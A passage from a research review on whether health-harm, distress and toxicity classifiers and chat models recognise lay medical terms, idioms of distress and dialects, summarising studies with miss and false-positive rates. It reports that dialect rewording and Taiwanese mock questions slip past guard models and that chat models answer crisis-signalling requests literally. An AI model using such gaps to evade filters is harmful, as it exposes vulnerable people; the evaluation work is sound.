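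These percentages are not comparable with Tse and Soergel's 75%, because a vocabulary had to link a lay term to a particular physician's term, not just contain a matching concept. Many of the pairs were also phrases such as "diabetes recipes" and "healthy diabetic diet" rather than names for an illness. The sample missed some of the most distinctive lay language, such as "the sugar", a regional name for diabetes, because the researchers selected only terms that contained fragments such as "diab" and "insul".

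Keselman and colleagues studied 1,046 frequent terms that software could not match, including the 753 that reviewers had accepted from the MedlinePlus searches and 293 from health forums. By hand, they found a UMLS concept for all but 64. They judged that 47 of these could belong in professional medical language. Many of the 47 combined existing concepts, as "bone cancer treatment" does. The other 17, including "cure" and "beauty marks", were uniquely lay. The 64 make up 6% of the terms the software could not match, so the share of all lay health terms without a UMLS concept would be smaller.

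Uniquely lay concepts made up 11 of the 293 forum terms (3.8%) but only 6 of the 753 search terms (0.8%). The researchers suggest that people imitate professional language when they search a medical site and write more naturally to their peers. The subject matter may explain part of the difference, since many of the forum posts were about sexual health. If the suggestion is right, vocabularies built from searches will fit formal questions to a chatbot better than informal, personal disclosures.

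Chinese lay and professional health terms do not always correspond one to one. *Mining and standardizing chinese consumer health terms* (Hou, Kang and colleagues, 2018) collected disease names from 8,436 questions on the online forum Baidu Knows and from 345 patient-education articles. It mapped 1,036 lay terms to 480 medical ones, an average of more than two lay names for each. Annotators worked in pairs, and on average 93.91% of the annotations made by either member of a pair were made by both.

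One of the lay terms, "three high", means high blood pressure, high blood sugar and high blood lipids together. Another is a misspelling of the short name for a stroke caused by a blocked artery, in which many forum users typed the same wrong character. The researchers filtered out exact professional terms before they began, so the study cannot show how often lay and professional terms differ. More of the lay terms came from the articles experts had written for the public than from the forum questions.

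### Missing words and missing concepts

If a system already covers a concept but lacks a lay word for it, developers only need to link the word to the concept. Once they link "nosebleed" to "epistaxis", everything the system stores about epistaxis applies to nosebleeds too. Similarly, a distress screen that already responds to "I have anxiety" needs a link showing that "my nerves are bad" can mean the same thing. Until someone adds that link, the screen may miss people who use the lay phrase. The link is easy to add, and a tester can check it by swapping one phrase for the other.

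A missing concept is harder to fix because the vocabulary has no suitable entry to link the lay term to. Chinese patients speak of Keshan disease, a heart-muscle disease named after the area where it is prevalent. The professional vocabulary that Hou and colleagues used had no exact entry for it, so they instructed annotators to choose the broader term "myocardiopathy". The broader term is good enough for finding articles, but a system that judges danger may need details it leaves out, such as how severe the disease is and how quickly it develops.

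A person's beliefs about an illness can put them at risk. Patrick and colleagues cite a study of rural African Americans in which people who said they had "sugar" were more likely than those who said "diabetes" to call their condition curable and not serious. Someone who believes that may take less care to control their blood glucose. A system that replaces "sugar" with "diabetes" identifies the illness but loses a clue that the person may be neglecting it. To use that clue, developers would need a category for the belief and examples of how people express it. Even then, the word alone would be weak evidence, since many people who say "sugar" understand the risks.

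Familiar words can also hide a serious condition when people use them in an unfamiliar sense. Some African Americans have used "the blood disease" for cancer and "low blood" for anaemia, and Patrick and colleagues warn that a doctor could easily mistake the two terms for synonyms. A system that made the same mistake would treat a report of cancer as one of anaemia.

In the Tuskegee syphilis study, US government doctors observed Black men with syphilis without their informed consent. Some of the men were told they had "bad blood". An official later said he had understood this to be the Black community's term for syphilis, but one survivor said nobody had ever mentioned syphilis to him.

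Mapping studies provide little evidence of how often laypeople use professional words in a different sense. Keselman and colleagues did not examine such cases, but they suspect that these are common and difficult to investigate.

These studies measured vocabulary and did not test any harm classifiers, so the 16% of forum occurrences without a close UMLS match is not a classifier's miss rate. A language model may have learned an expression from ordinary text even though the UMLS lacks it. A classifier whose vocabulary includes the right word may still misjudge the message.

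The open consumer health vocabulary contains 152,338 terms, most of them lay terms, according to *Ranking Medical Terms to Support Expansion of Lay Language Resources*. *An automated method to enrich consumer health vocabularies using GloVe word embeddings* reports that the vocabulary links to roughly 56,000 UMLS concepts and was last updated in 2011. It therefore lacks "Long Covid", which patients coined in 2020. Researchers have developed ways to expand such lists automatically, but a system that relies on the 2011 version will not have the new terms.

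### Have language models closed the gap?

Language models learn everyday health language from forums, articles and other ordinary text, so they don't need someone to add each word to a list. To test how well this works, *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) reworded multiple-choice medical questions as a patient might say them, keeping the clinical meaning, and compared the accuracy of 13 models on the two versions. The questions covered 15 languages, divided into three groups by how much text is available in each language.

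Rewording the questions barely changed the models' accuracy. No model lost more than 1 percentage point in any group of languages, and one gained 2 points in one group. Accuracy varied far more between languages, with Gemini 2.5 Pro answering 80% of the original questions correctly in widely used languages such as English and Hindi, but only 45% in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali.

This is good evidence that language models can handle common lay wording in factual questions. All 13 models tested are now well behind the best available, so current models probably do at least as well. But the test was fairly easy. Most of the source material came from MedlinePlus, which already explains medicine to the public, so the original questions may not have been very technical. The answer options also gave the models clues that a patient's message would not. And because the rewording preserved the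 clinical meaning, the test covers differences in wording but not the different beliefs behind terms like "water in the lungs" or "sugar".

The paper also gives an example closer to harm detection. A patient says his chest feels as if a truck were sitting on it when he walks, and the pain spreads to his jaw and left arm. He doesn't want to go to hospital and asks whether he can just rest. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions does not show how often a model would recognise this as a possible heart attack.

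Smaller models did worse on a harder test. In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 3,600 sets of invented patient descriptions. Each set describes the same symptoms in three versions, one clear, one with some rambling and hesitation, and one with a great deal of both. The researchers trained three fairly small models to name the illness using only the clear descriptions, then tested them on all three versions.

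| Version of the description | BERT | ClinicalBERT | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Some noise | 86.7% | 83.8% | 92.5% |
| Heavy noise | 79.2% | 86.2% | 87.1% |

BERT's error rate rose from 1.7% to 20.8%. ClinicalBERT, which was trained on hospital notes, also lost accuracy, although it was slightly more accurate with heavy noise than with lighter noise.

Vocabulary may account for little of this drop. In the paper's example, a patient with psoriasis mentions "dents" in her nails, which a doctor would call "pitting". She uses the word in all three versions, including the clear one. The noisy versions add a sunburn at the beach, a new cat and several points where she loses her train of thought. A model that fails on them may interpret "dents" correctly but miss the symptom because of the digressions. Separating the two causes would require one version that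 changes only the words and another that adds only the rambling.

The results still matter for harm classifiers because operators often choose small models for speed and people in distress may not write clearly. A classifier trained only on clearly written examples could miss a serious symptom in a long, rambling message, even if its vocabulary covers every word.

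## Do automated systems recognise distress in slang and local idiom?

An idiom of distress is a community's customary way of expressing suffering. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe may say "thinking too much" for what a clinician would call depression or anxiety, and English speakers in many places talk about bad "nerves". Unlike a lay name for an illness, an idiom of distress need not correspond to any one diagnosis. "Thinking too much" can describe grief, worry about money or real danger, and people who share the idiom work out which is meant from the speaker's situation.

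A system that interprets "I'm thinking too much" literally will treat it as a complaint about overthinking, and a keyword search for "depressed" won't match it. Adding the phrase to the keyword list would identify some people in distress, but it would also flag ordinary uses, such as telling a friend to stop thinking too much about a seating plan. Literal interpretation also causes false alarms, as when a system flags the exaggeration common in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, as a sign of self-harm.

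*Psychologist in a Pocket*, a paper on building a depression word list for a phone app, concludes that people's own expressions of depression may differ from the wording of tests and diagnostic manuals. This problem often affects datasets too. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving depression detection with multilingual language models* describes an Arabic dataset whose makers searched X for words that express mental illness, and a Russian one whose makers searched the social network VKontakte for keywords suggested by psychologists. People who expressed distress in other words are probably missing from both. A classifier trained and tested on such data could score very well and still miss them.

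### Signs of depression that depend on race

Some researchers have looked for statistical signs of depression in everyday writing instead of explicit mentions of it. The best-established sign was frequent use of "I", "me" and "my", which psychologists took as evidence of self-focus. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested whether such signs worked equally well for Black and White Americans. They selected 434 Black and 434 White participants with similar ages and genders from 2,179 people who had filled in a standard depression questionnaire and shared their Facebook posts.

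White participants with more severe depression used "I" more often. Black participants used "I" more than White participants overall, but their use did not rise with severity. A classifier that counted "I" would therefore tend to overestimate depression in Black writers who are well, and could not identify those who are ill. Five of the study's 23 negative-emotion topics, including worthlessness and not belonging, also became more common with severity only among White participants.

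The researchers then trained models to predict questionnaire scores from the posts. These are the correlations between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Training data | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Predictions from the model trained on White participants' posts accounted for about 15% of the variation in depression scores among White participants and less than 2% among Black participants (these shares are squared correlations). Training on Black participants' posts did not improve predictions for Black participants, so their absence from training data can't be the whole explanation. Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it may show in features they did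 not measure, such as other kinds of words or tone of voice.

Two published replies disputed this. In *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) objected that Facebook posts are public, so people who fear stigma or discrimination may keep their distress out of them and express it in private conversations, in therapy or to a chatbot. If that is right, the posts contained no unfamiliar expressions of distress for the models to overlook. Sharath Guntuku, who co-wrote the study, told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the exact reason was unknown and could include differences in what people disclose on social media.

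Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, noted that the model trained on Black participants' posts did better on White participants (0.20) than on Black ones (0.13), which is odd because models usually do best on the kind of data they learned from. Chance could account for this. With 434 people in each group, every correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.09, so the two figures are not reliably different. The gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is too large to dismiss as chance. Wang also argued that the researchers had used BERT, an early language model, in a weak form, because they fed its ready-made numerical representations of the posts into a regression instead of training BERT itself on the task. Wang therefore considered it premature to conclude that depression might not show in Black people's language.

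Later work fits De Freitas's view that the setting matters. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* links depressive symptoms to the way people write about bad experiences but not good ones. The "I" marker also fails in some other languages. It contributed little in *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis*, whose authors suspect this is partly because depressed people on the Chinese platform Weibo often leave out the subject of a sentence. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* reports no significant link in Korean speech, where speakers also tend to drop pronouns. However, all the participants had bipolar disorder, which may have weakened the marker.

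### Indirect distress in Singapore

Current chat models are more likely than these classifiers to know a local expression. In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) built a set of 10,003 messages to test how such models respond to indirect expressions of distress, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. About nine in ten of the messages come from Singaporean online communities, and the rest come from five public datasets.

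The researchers first screened posts for relevance to mental health, using keyword patterns and classifiers, and deliberately kept some uncertain posts with no explicit keywords. They then assigned each post to one of four settings: a forum, a chat with a support bot, a search box or an intake form. The forum posts, about 38% of the total, keep the writers' own words, with identifying details removed. Language models rewrote the others to suit the setting and an invented Singaporean persona.

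Two of the researchers reviewed 270 rewrites and estimated that 10.1% changed the severity of the original message. An automated checker had put the failure rate at 2% to 4% for the three models that did the rewriting. The reviewers gave the rewrites an average of 4.35 out of 5 for local style, but their ratings agreed no better than chance, so the score is weak evidence that the rewrites sound like real Singaporeans. The set is also a poor test of the newest slang because the original posts are fairly old. They peak in 2020, and many mention "CB", short for "circuit breaker", Singapore's name for its lockdown that year.

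To find out what a good response would be, Tan and colleagues asked three peer supporters and three clinicians to label the same 30 messages for what the writer was going through, why the writer had sent the message and how an AI system should respond. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of labels two people share divided by the number of different labels they use between them. If two people both choose "distress" and "offer support", but one adds "seeking relief" and the other adds "seeking connection", they share two of four labels, which gives 0.5. Average agreement was 0.51 among peer supporters and 0.55 among clinicians.

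The practitioners mostly agreed on whether a message showed suicidal intent. Agreement was 0.90 in both groups, on a scale that corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does. It was only 0.25 among clinicians on whether a message showed distress without any wish to die or self-injure, and 0.07 among peer supporters on whether the AI should give advice. Even people who know the local expressions may therefore disagree about how to respond to a message.

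The six practitioners could not label all 10,003 messages this way, so the researchers built a profile of each one, using a language model to imitate that person's labels on the 30 messages. On messages held back from this process, the profiles matched the practitioners' labels with an F1 of about 0.7. Across the whole set, the share of messages labelled harmless ranged from 27% for one clinician's profile to 55% for one peer supporter's.

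The researchers tested five chat models on 2,001 of the messages, with extra weight on uncommon and severe cases. For each message, every profile included a list of what a good reply should do, such as offer support, ask a follow-up question or direct the writer to professional help. Three other language models judged whether the reply was appropriate and did everything on the list. The ranges below run from the strictest to the most lenient of the three profiles in each group.

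| Chat model | Fully satisfactory, peer-support profiles | Fully satisfactory, clinician profiles | Asked a follow-up question when a profile called for one (peer support / clinician) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 64.8–90.5% | 37.0–77.7% | 74.4% / 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.9–88.5% | 37.2–67.6% | 82.5% / 71.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 51.4–83.7% | 32.9–66.0% | 73.3% / 63.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 44.0–80.8% | 28.6–57.1% | 67.5% / 60.0% |
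| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.7–78.6% | 26.5–56.8% | 73.6% / 63.5% |

The choice of profile affected the scores more than the choice of chat model did, partly because some profiles listed more behaviours than others. The strictest clinician profile listed three per message on average, while the most lenient peer-support profile listed fewer than two. Under that clinician profile, only 11% to 13% of replies failed outright, and more than half were appropriate but incomplete.

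The results on follow-up questions are probably the most informative about how well the models handle idioms. Every chat model offered support in at least 90% of the cases that called for it, but a model can sympathise with a sad-sounding message without understanding it. The models were less reliable at asking follow-up questions, which are the safest way to find out what the writer of an ambiguous message means.

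These figures don't measure how often the models failed to recognise distress, because a model could recognise it and still fall short by leaving out one item on a profile's list. The set also contains no matching messages in standard wording, so it can't show that local expressions caused the failures. The researchers tested the chat models without the separate classifiers or helpline banners that a finished product may have.

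### Recognising a crisis and still answering the literal question

A chat model may recognise that a message signals danger and still respond badly. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested five chat models on about 2,000 English messages from public mental-health datasets, with no instructions about how to respond. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

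Average ratings were high, from 4.5 to 4.9, but some replies failed seriously. Of Grok 4 Fast's replies to messages about self-harm, 17.5% received the lowest rating, compared with no more than 1.2% of GPT-5-nano's. All five models had trouble with indirect messages, including requests for information that might signal danger without mentioning the writer's state of mind. They were more likely to answer such requests neutrally and factually, even though language models could label the same messages as signs of a crisis when asked to classify them. Aziz and colleagues similarly found that chat models can distinguish harmful prompts internally and still fail to refuse them. Teaching a model more idioms would not be enough to fix such failures.

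Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues describe the weakness on indirect messages but give no separate rate for it. Their method may also have hidden some misses. GPT-4o-mini sorted the messages into types of crisis before rating any replies, and it put 60% of the messages under "no crisis". If it failed to recognise an idiom at that stage, it would then have rated the reply by the standards for an ordinary message.

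Labels from human experts would also have been an imperfect standard. Four experts labelled a separate set of 206 messages, and when one saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. The models in the study are small or fast versions from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the best current systems.

### How well do moderation services grade distress?

Many chatbot operators rely on a moderation service, which scores text for categories such as self-harm. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) compared OpenAI's moderation service with language models given a psychiatrist's definitions of four risk levels. They collected 516 English posts by browsing a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, so no keyword search limited the wording. The psychiatrist then assigned a risk level to each post.

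OpenAI's service doesn't produce levels, so the researchers converted its scores to levels in two ways. The table gives F1 for the more successful conversion and for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the prompted models. The service's figure for "Behaviour" and Claude's for "Ideation" were calculated from the published averages.

| Level | Meaning | Posts | OpenAI moderation | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
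| Indicator | Mentions suicide with no sign of personal risk | 127 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Ideation | Hopelessness or a wish not to exist, without a plan | 54 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Behaviour | Active suicidal thoughts with signs of planning | 123 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Attempt | A past attempt or immediate danger | 212 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The "Ideation" level was the hardest for every kind of system. It includes feeling like a burden and emotional exhaustion, which people often express indirectly. OpenAI's service tended to rate posts too high, placing 21 of the 54 "Ideation" posts and 69 of the 123 "Behaviour" posts at the top level. It was much better at separating the two lower levels from the two upper ones, with an F1 of 0.86. But on 405 short sentences written by a clinician, 180 of which did not refer to suicide, its F1 for this task fell to between 0.40 and 0.43 because it rated many milder statements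 too high.

Overestimating distress can also do harm. A system that treats exhaustion as an emergency may trigger an unwanted intervention, and the person may be less willing to confide in anyone afterwards. Reviewers who see too many false emergencies may start to overlook real ones.

The comparison favours the prompted models in one respect, since the same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, labelled the posts and wrote the prompt. Two other psychiatrists labelled 20 of the posts and never differed from the original labels by more than one level, but only one person labelled the other 496. Krishnan and colleagues did not run the language models with a plain prompt, so the results cannot separate the benefit of clinical definitions from that of a more capable model. Every post came from a crisis forum, so the study provides no miss rate for ordinary traffic. The researchers also did not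 test slang separately.

### Does a model trained for the language do better?

If unfamiliar expressions are the problem, a model trained mainly on the speaker's language should have an advantage. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this with real conversations. Callers to Lebanon's national suicide-prevention helpline speak Levantine Arabic, which differs from standard written Arabic, and religious and social taboos affect how they talk about suicide.

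Speech recognition software adapted to the dialect transcribed the calls at the helpline, and another program removed names before the researchers received the text. Operators had recorded callers' answers to standard questions about suicidal thoughts, and the researchers used these answers to label the calls. A call counted as high risk if the caller had thought of a method, had some intention to act or had a plan. The researchers also used a language model to translate every transcript into English, then trained and tested models on both the original and translated transcripts.

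| Main model, high-risk calls | AUC before training on the calls | AUC after | High-risk test calls found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic-centred model on the Arabic text | 0.59 | 0.91 | 12 of 18 |
| General model on the English translation | 0.85 | 0.93 | 16 of 18 |

Before it was trained on real calls, the Arabic-centred model detected none of the high-risk test calls. Its specialisation in Arabic was not enough by itself, but training on only 237 real calls made a large difference.

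The final results do not show that translation is better. The two rows differ in both model and language, and a difference of four calls is too small to be conclusive. The researchers also left out 29 of 438 transcripts because the translation was faulty or incomplete. They removed these calls from both versions to keep the comparison fair, but a helpline that relied on translation would still have to handle such calls.

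The calls are also an easier test of idiom than messages sent to a chatbot. Operators asked callers directly about suicidal thoughts, so a transcript may contain a plain question and a plain answer even if the caller began indirectly. Both models were less accurate on a milder category, which covered a wish to be dead and general suicidal thoughts, with an AUC of 0.82 for the Arabic text and 0.87 for the English translation.

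## Are dialect speakers over-flagged, under-protected or both?

Dialect speakers are over-flagged if a classifier's false-positive rate is higher in their dialect than in the standard language, and they may lose posts or accounts as a result. They are under-protected if it misses a larger share of harmful posts in their dialect, because threats and abuse in a dialect often target other people who speak it.

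Dialect speakers are both over-flagged and under-protected, but usually by different systems. Several toxicity classifiers over-flag African American English. OpenAI's moderation service rarely flags harmless text in the five English dialects tested so far, but it misses slightly more harm in four of them. In a test from Taiwan, one guard model missed more than 40% of harmful prompts, while another flagged harmless political questions.

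### African American English on Twitter

The best-known evidence of over-flagging comes from two 2019 studies. Tweets aren't labeled by dialect, so both studies inferred it with an existing statistical model. That model was trained on about 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data to learn which words are typical of areas with many Black residents. It measures a tweet's wording, which is only a rough guide to the writer's race.

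*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. In the first, the more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely crowdworkers were to have labelled it "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42). The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and tested it on other tweets from the same collection. "White-aligned" tweets use wording typical of areas with many white residents.

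| Result | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Non-offensive tweets labelled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets labelled harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |

By the crowdworkers' labels, the classifier over-flagged African American English but missed less harm in it. Its overall accuracy was also higher on those tweets, which hid the over-flagging. It could reach 94.3% accuracy with so many false alarms only if at least 87% of those tweets were labelled "offensive", and a classifier that flags nearly everything in such a set looks accurate.

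The real false-positive rate may be even higher. If crowdworkers mistook a friendly tweet for an insult, the test counted the classifier as correct when it made the same mistake.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifier on tweets from 4,132 people who had stated their race, so they did not have to infer dialect. The classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by Black authors offensive. Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the comparison assumes that the two groups' tweets were equally toxic on average.

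Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They compared 1.1 million tweets by users whose wording was typical of Black areas with 14.5 million by users whose wording was typical of white areas. The classifiers flagged the first group more often in nine of eleven categories. The gap was widest for one classifier that labelled 17.3% of the first group offensive, compared with 6.5% of the second.

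Part of the gap comes from individual words. One reclaimed slur was fifteen times as common in the Black-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones. Among tweets containing it, the same classifier labelled 41.8% of Black-aligned tweets and 34.7% of white-aligned ones offensive, a much narrower gap. It labelled fewer of the Black-aligned tweets hate speech, 57.8% compared with 64.5%. But among tweets containing a common sexist insult, another classifier labelled Black-aligned tweets hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones. Subject matter may contribute too. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) found that some topics were both strongly associated with African American English and often labelled abusive.

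Choosing annotators for their expertise did not solve the problem. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the five datasets, yet the classifier trained on it still classified Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned tweets.

### Telling annotators the likely dialect

Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators would judge tweets differently if they knew more about the writer. They showed 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of crowdworkers and collected five answers per tweet from each group. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the writer's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

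| Information given | "Is it offensive to you?" | "Could it offend anyone?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Only the drop from 26.9% to 23.2% was small enough to be due to chance. So annotators probably gave some of the "offensive" labels in these datasets because they lacked information about the writer.

The experiment can't show that the new labels were more accurate. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. A stronger test would compare the workers' answers with those of dialect speakers.

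### Later tests of toxicity classifiers

Newer work confirmed the over-flagging in more systems. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested three toxicity classifiers and three tools that judge whether a text is positive or negative. They counted expressions from a dictionary of African American English in tweets, YouTube captions and spoken interviews, and accounted for differences in grammar and vocabulary. Most tools gave worse scores to texts with more of these expressions. The effect was weaker in the interviews than online.

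Even a harmless respelling can raise a sentence's toxicity score. Perspective API scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24. A version of the open classifier Detoxify designed to reduce bias scored them at 0.02 and 0.53, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would flag only the respelled sentence.

A classifier can over-flag dialect speakers less without missing much more abuse. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect abuse while discouraging it from using signs of African American English. Its false-positive rate on the dialect fell substantially, with little loss in detection.

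Some services make both kinds of error. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that five commercial moderation services over-flagged reclaimed slurs and missed implicit hate. Sabadin and colleagues attribute both errors to reliance on surface wording.

### Five dialects and three filters

*Not Safe for All*, from August 2026, extended the question to African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. Chicano English is a variety influenced by Spanish. The researchers started with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts for image generators, all in standard American English. GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in all five dialects, using a few example sentences for each dialect.

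A different language model translated the dialect prompts back into standard English to check whether they had kept their meaning. OpenAI's moderation service gave the original and the back-translation the same result in 98.9% of pairs, and another model rated the content as the same in 98.5%, so the rewriting seems to have preserved most of the meaning. But no native speakers checked the prompts, and a back-translation can be accurate even if no speaker would write the dialect version.

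The study tested three text filters: NSFW-T, a small trained classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service. Each cell gives the miss rate followed by the false-positive rate, calculated from the published detection rates and differences.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 28.4% / 15.6% | 62.7% / 3.8% | 70.0% / 0.2% |
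| African American | 11.9% / 32.4% | 47.6% / 8.1% | 73.1% / 0.1% |
| Chicano | 23.9% / 43.8% | 54.8% / 2.8% | 71.8% / 0.2% |
| Singaporean | 25.9% / 21.3% | 58.1% / 8.6% | 71.5% / 0.3% |
| Indian | 30.6% / 15.7% | 65.4% / 1.3% | 70.2% / 0.2% |
| Jamaican | 26.8% / 8.0% | 58.3% / 6.5% | 74.6% / 0.2% |

No filter was clearly worse on both measures for any dialect, but a person who uses several services could still face both errors. For example, NSFW-T flags more of the harmless prompts in African American English, while OpenAI's service misses more of the harmful ones.

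NSFW-T over-flagged Chicano and African American English heavily and Singaporean English to a lesser extent. In African American English, its false-positive rate and recall were both about 16 percentage points higher than in standard English, so it flagged more harmful and harmless prompts alike. A higher threshold for the dialect might reverse much of that increase. Chicano English is a harder case because the false-positive rate rose by 28 points and recall by less than 5, so the filter was much worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Indian English speakers were slightly under-protected. In Jamaican English, the filter made fewer errors of both kinds than in standard English.

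**LatentGuard** caught more harmful prompts in every dialect except Indian English, where it missed slightly more. The paper describes the extra detections as over-flagging, but the filter is supposed to catch harmful prompts. It is more worrying that LatentGuard flagged harmless prompts about twice as often in African American, Singaporean and Jamaican English.

OpenAI's service under-protected speakers of every dialect except Indian English, where the change was too small to be meaningful. For every 100 harmful prompts it caught in standard English, it caught about 90 in African American English and 85 in Jamaican English. It missed 70% of harmful prompts in standard English, but more than a third of the prompts labelled harmful involve logos, cartoon characters or political subjects, which the service is not designed to flag. Its miss rate also rose from 68.1% in standard German to 75.9%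 in Bavarian, and from 72.3% in standard Arabic to 74.8% in Egyptian Arabic. False positives did not change significantly in either language.

Filters might make more errors on any unusual text, not just dialect. To test this, the researchers added random typing errors to the standard prompts until the errors shifted a text model's numerical representation of each prompt as far as the dialect version did. In the comparison for Chicano English, typing errors left NSFW-T's false-positive rate almost unchanged, so unusual spelling alone can't explain the over-flagging. The evidence that dialect itself makes OpenAI's service miss harmful prompts is weaker, because typing errors raised its miss rate by 2.8 points in the comparison for Jamaican English, more than half of the 4.6-point rise for the dialect.

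False alarms can also distort an image without blocking it. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety signal to every prompt, appeared to distort 20.2% of harmless images requested in standard English and between 39.7% and 49.8% of those requested in dialect. The automated measure behind these figures can wrongly count a change of style or layout as censorship.

The researchers then retrained the model underlying NSFW-T to see whether a lack of dialect in the training data could cause over-flagging. When they used only standard English, false-positive rates in the dialects differed from the standard English rate by an average of 11.5 points. When about 40 of the training prompts (1%) were in dialect, the gap shrank to 0.1 points. Real dialect would probably require more examples, because GPT-5.4 wrote both the training and test prompts, and the retrained model may have learned GPT-5.4's writing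 patterns. The task was also unusually easy, with an accuracy of over 99.9%.

### How far can we trust converted dialect?

The conversion may have added more than dialect. The example sentences given to GPT-5.4 came from *EnDive* (2025), which tests language models in several dialects. One of its examples for African American English contains mild profanity, and two for Chicano English mention fighting. In one of the converted prompts, "exhausted" became "tired as hell". A filter that reacts to profanity would seem biased against the dialect even if it handled its grammar perfectly.

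Chicano English had the highest false-positive rate in the study, but its conversions were also the least reliable. The model that compared content rated 93.2% of the harmless Chicano English prompts as matching their originals, compared with at least 97.2% for each of the other dialects.

Language models also tend to write dialect differently from the people who speak it. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared text from three models with interviews and tweets. In the interviews, speakers used multiple negatives, as in "I don't never have no problems", in 515 of every 10,000 sentences, while the models' imitations used them in 23 to 231. Gemma used "ain't" about three times as often as the speakers, and GPT-4o-mini hardly used it. The imitation interviews also leaned on stereotypes of poverty, gangs and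 crime, which a harm classifier might react to regardless of dialect. These models are older than GPT-5.4, and rewriting a fixed prompt leaves less room for such additions than inventing a life story.

Rules that convert grammar and spelling are more predictable, but they too can produce text that few people would write. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which score possible answers while a chatbot is in training, on both rule-converted and human-written text. Speakers of African American English had rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. All 17 models gave higher scores to standard English than to the rule-converted text. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models gave higher scores to standard English, nine gave higher scores to African American English, and two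 showed no clear difference.

The human-written pairs were mostly social media posts, not answers to prompts, which may explain part of the difference. The rules also turned standard English into dialect, whereas people had translated the human-written dialect into standard English, so some models may have favored the original over the translation. If harm classifiers also react to signs of conversion, tests with converted text will overstate or understate the effect of real dialect.

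Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that two chat models refused fewer requests worded in African American English or Singlish, and they add a similar caution about this finding.

The Twitter studies found over-flagging of African American English in people's own words, so that finding does not depend on converted text. The evidence for the other four English dialects is much weaker because it comes from testing three filters on one language model's imitation of each dialect. The gaps for real speakers could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

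### Taiwanese Mandarin

Mandarin, like English, varies between regions. In Taiwan, *xífù* usually means "daughter-in-law", while in other Mandarin-speaking regions it often means "wife". In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested guard models on 665 prompts from a Taiwanese collection, 133 of them harmful.

Llama Guard missed 58 of the harmful prompts, or 43.6%. About 69% of the misses were mock questions, a style common on Taiwanese forums. These look like idle curiosity, but forum users understand them as insults or hostile wishes. A classifier whose vocabulary covers every word in such a question could still miss the hostile meaning, so adding slang would fix only some of the misses. Other misses involved vocabulary, including words from Taiwanese Hokkien, another language spoken on the island, written in Chinese characters chosen for their sound.

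Qwen3Guard made the opposite error, flagging 21 of the 532 harmless prompts in strict mode. Of those 21, 18 were about politics, including one that asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. These flags are partly a disagreement about policy, since political subjects that are routine in Taiwan are sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking places.

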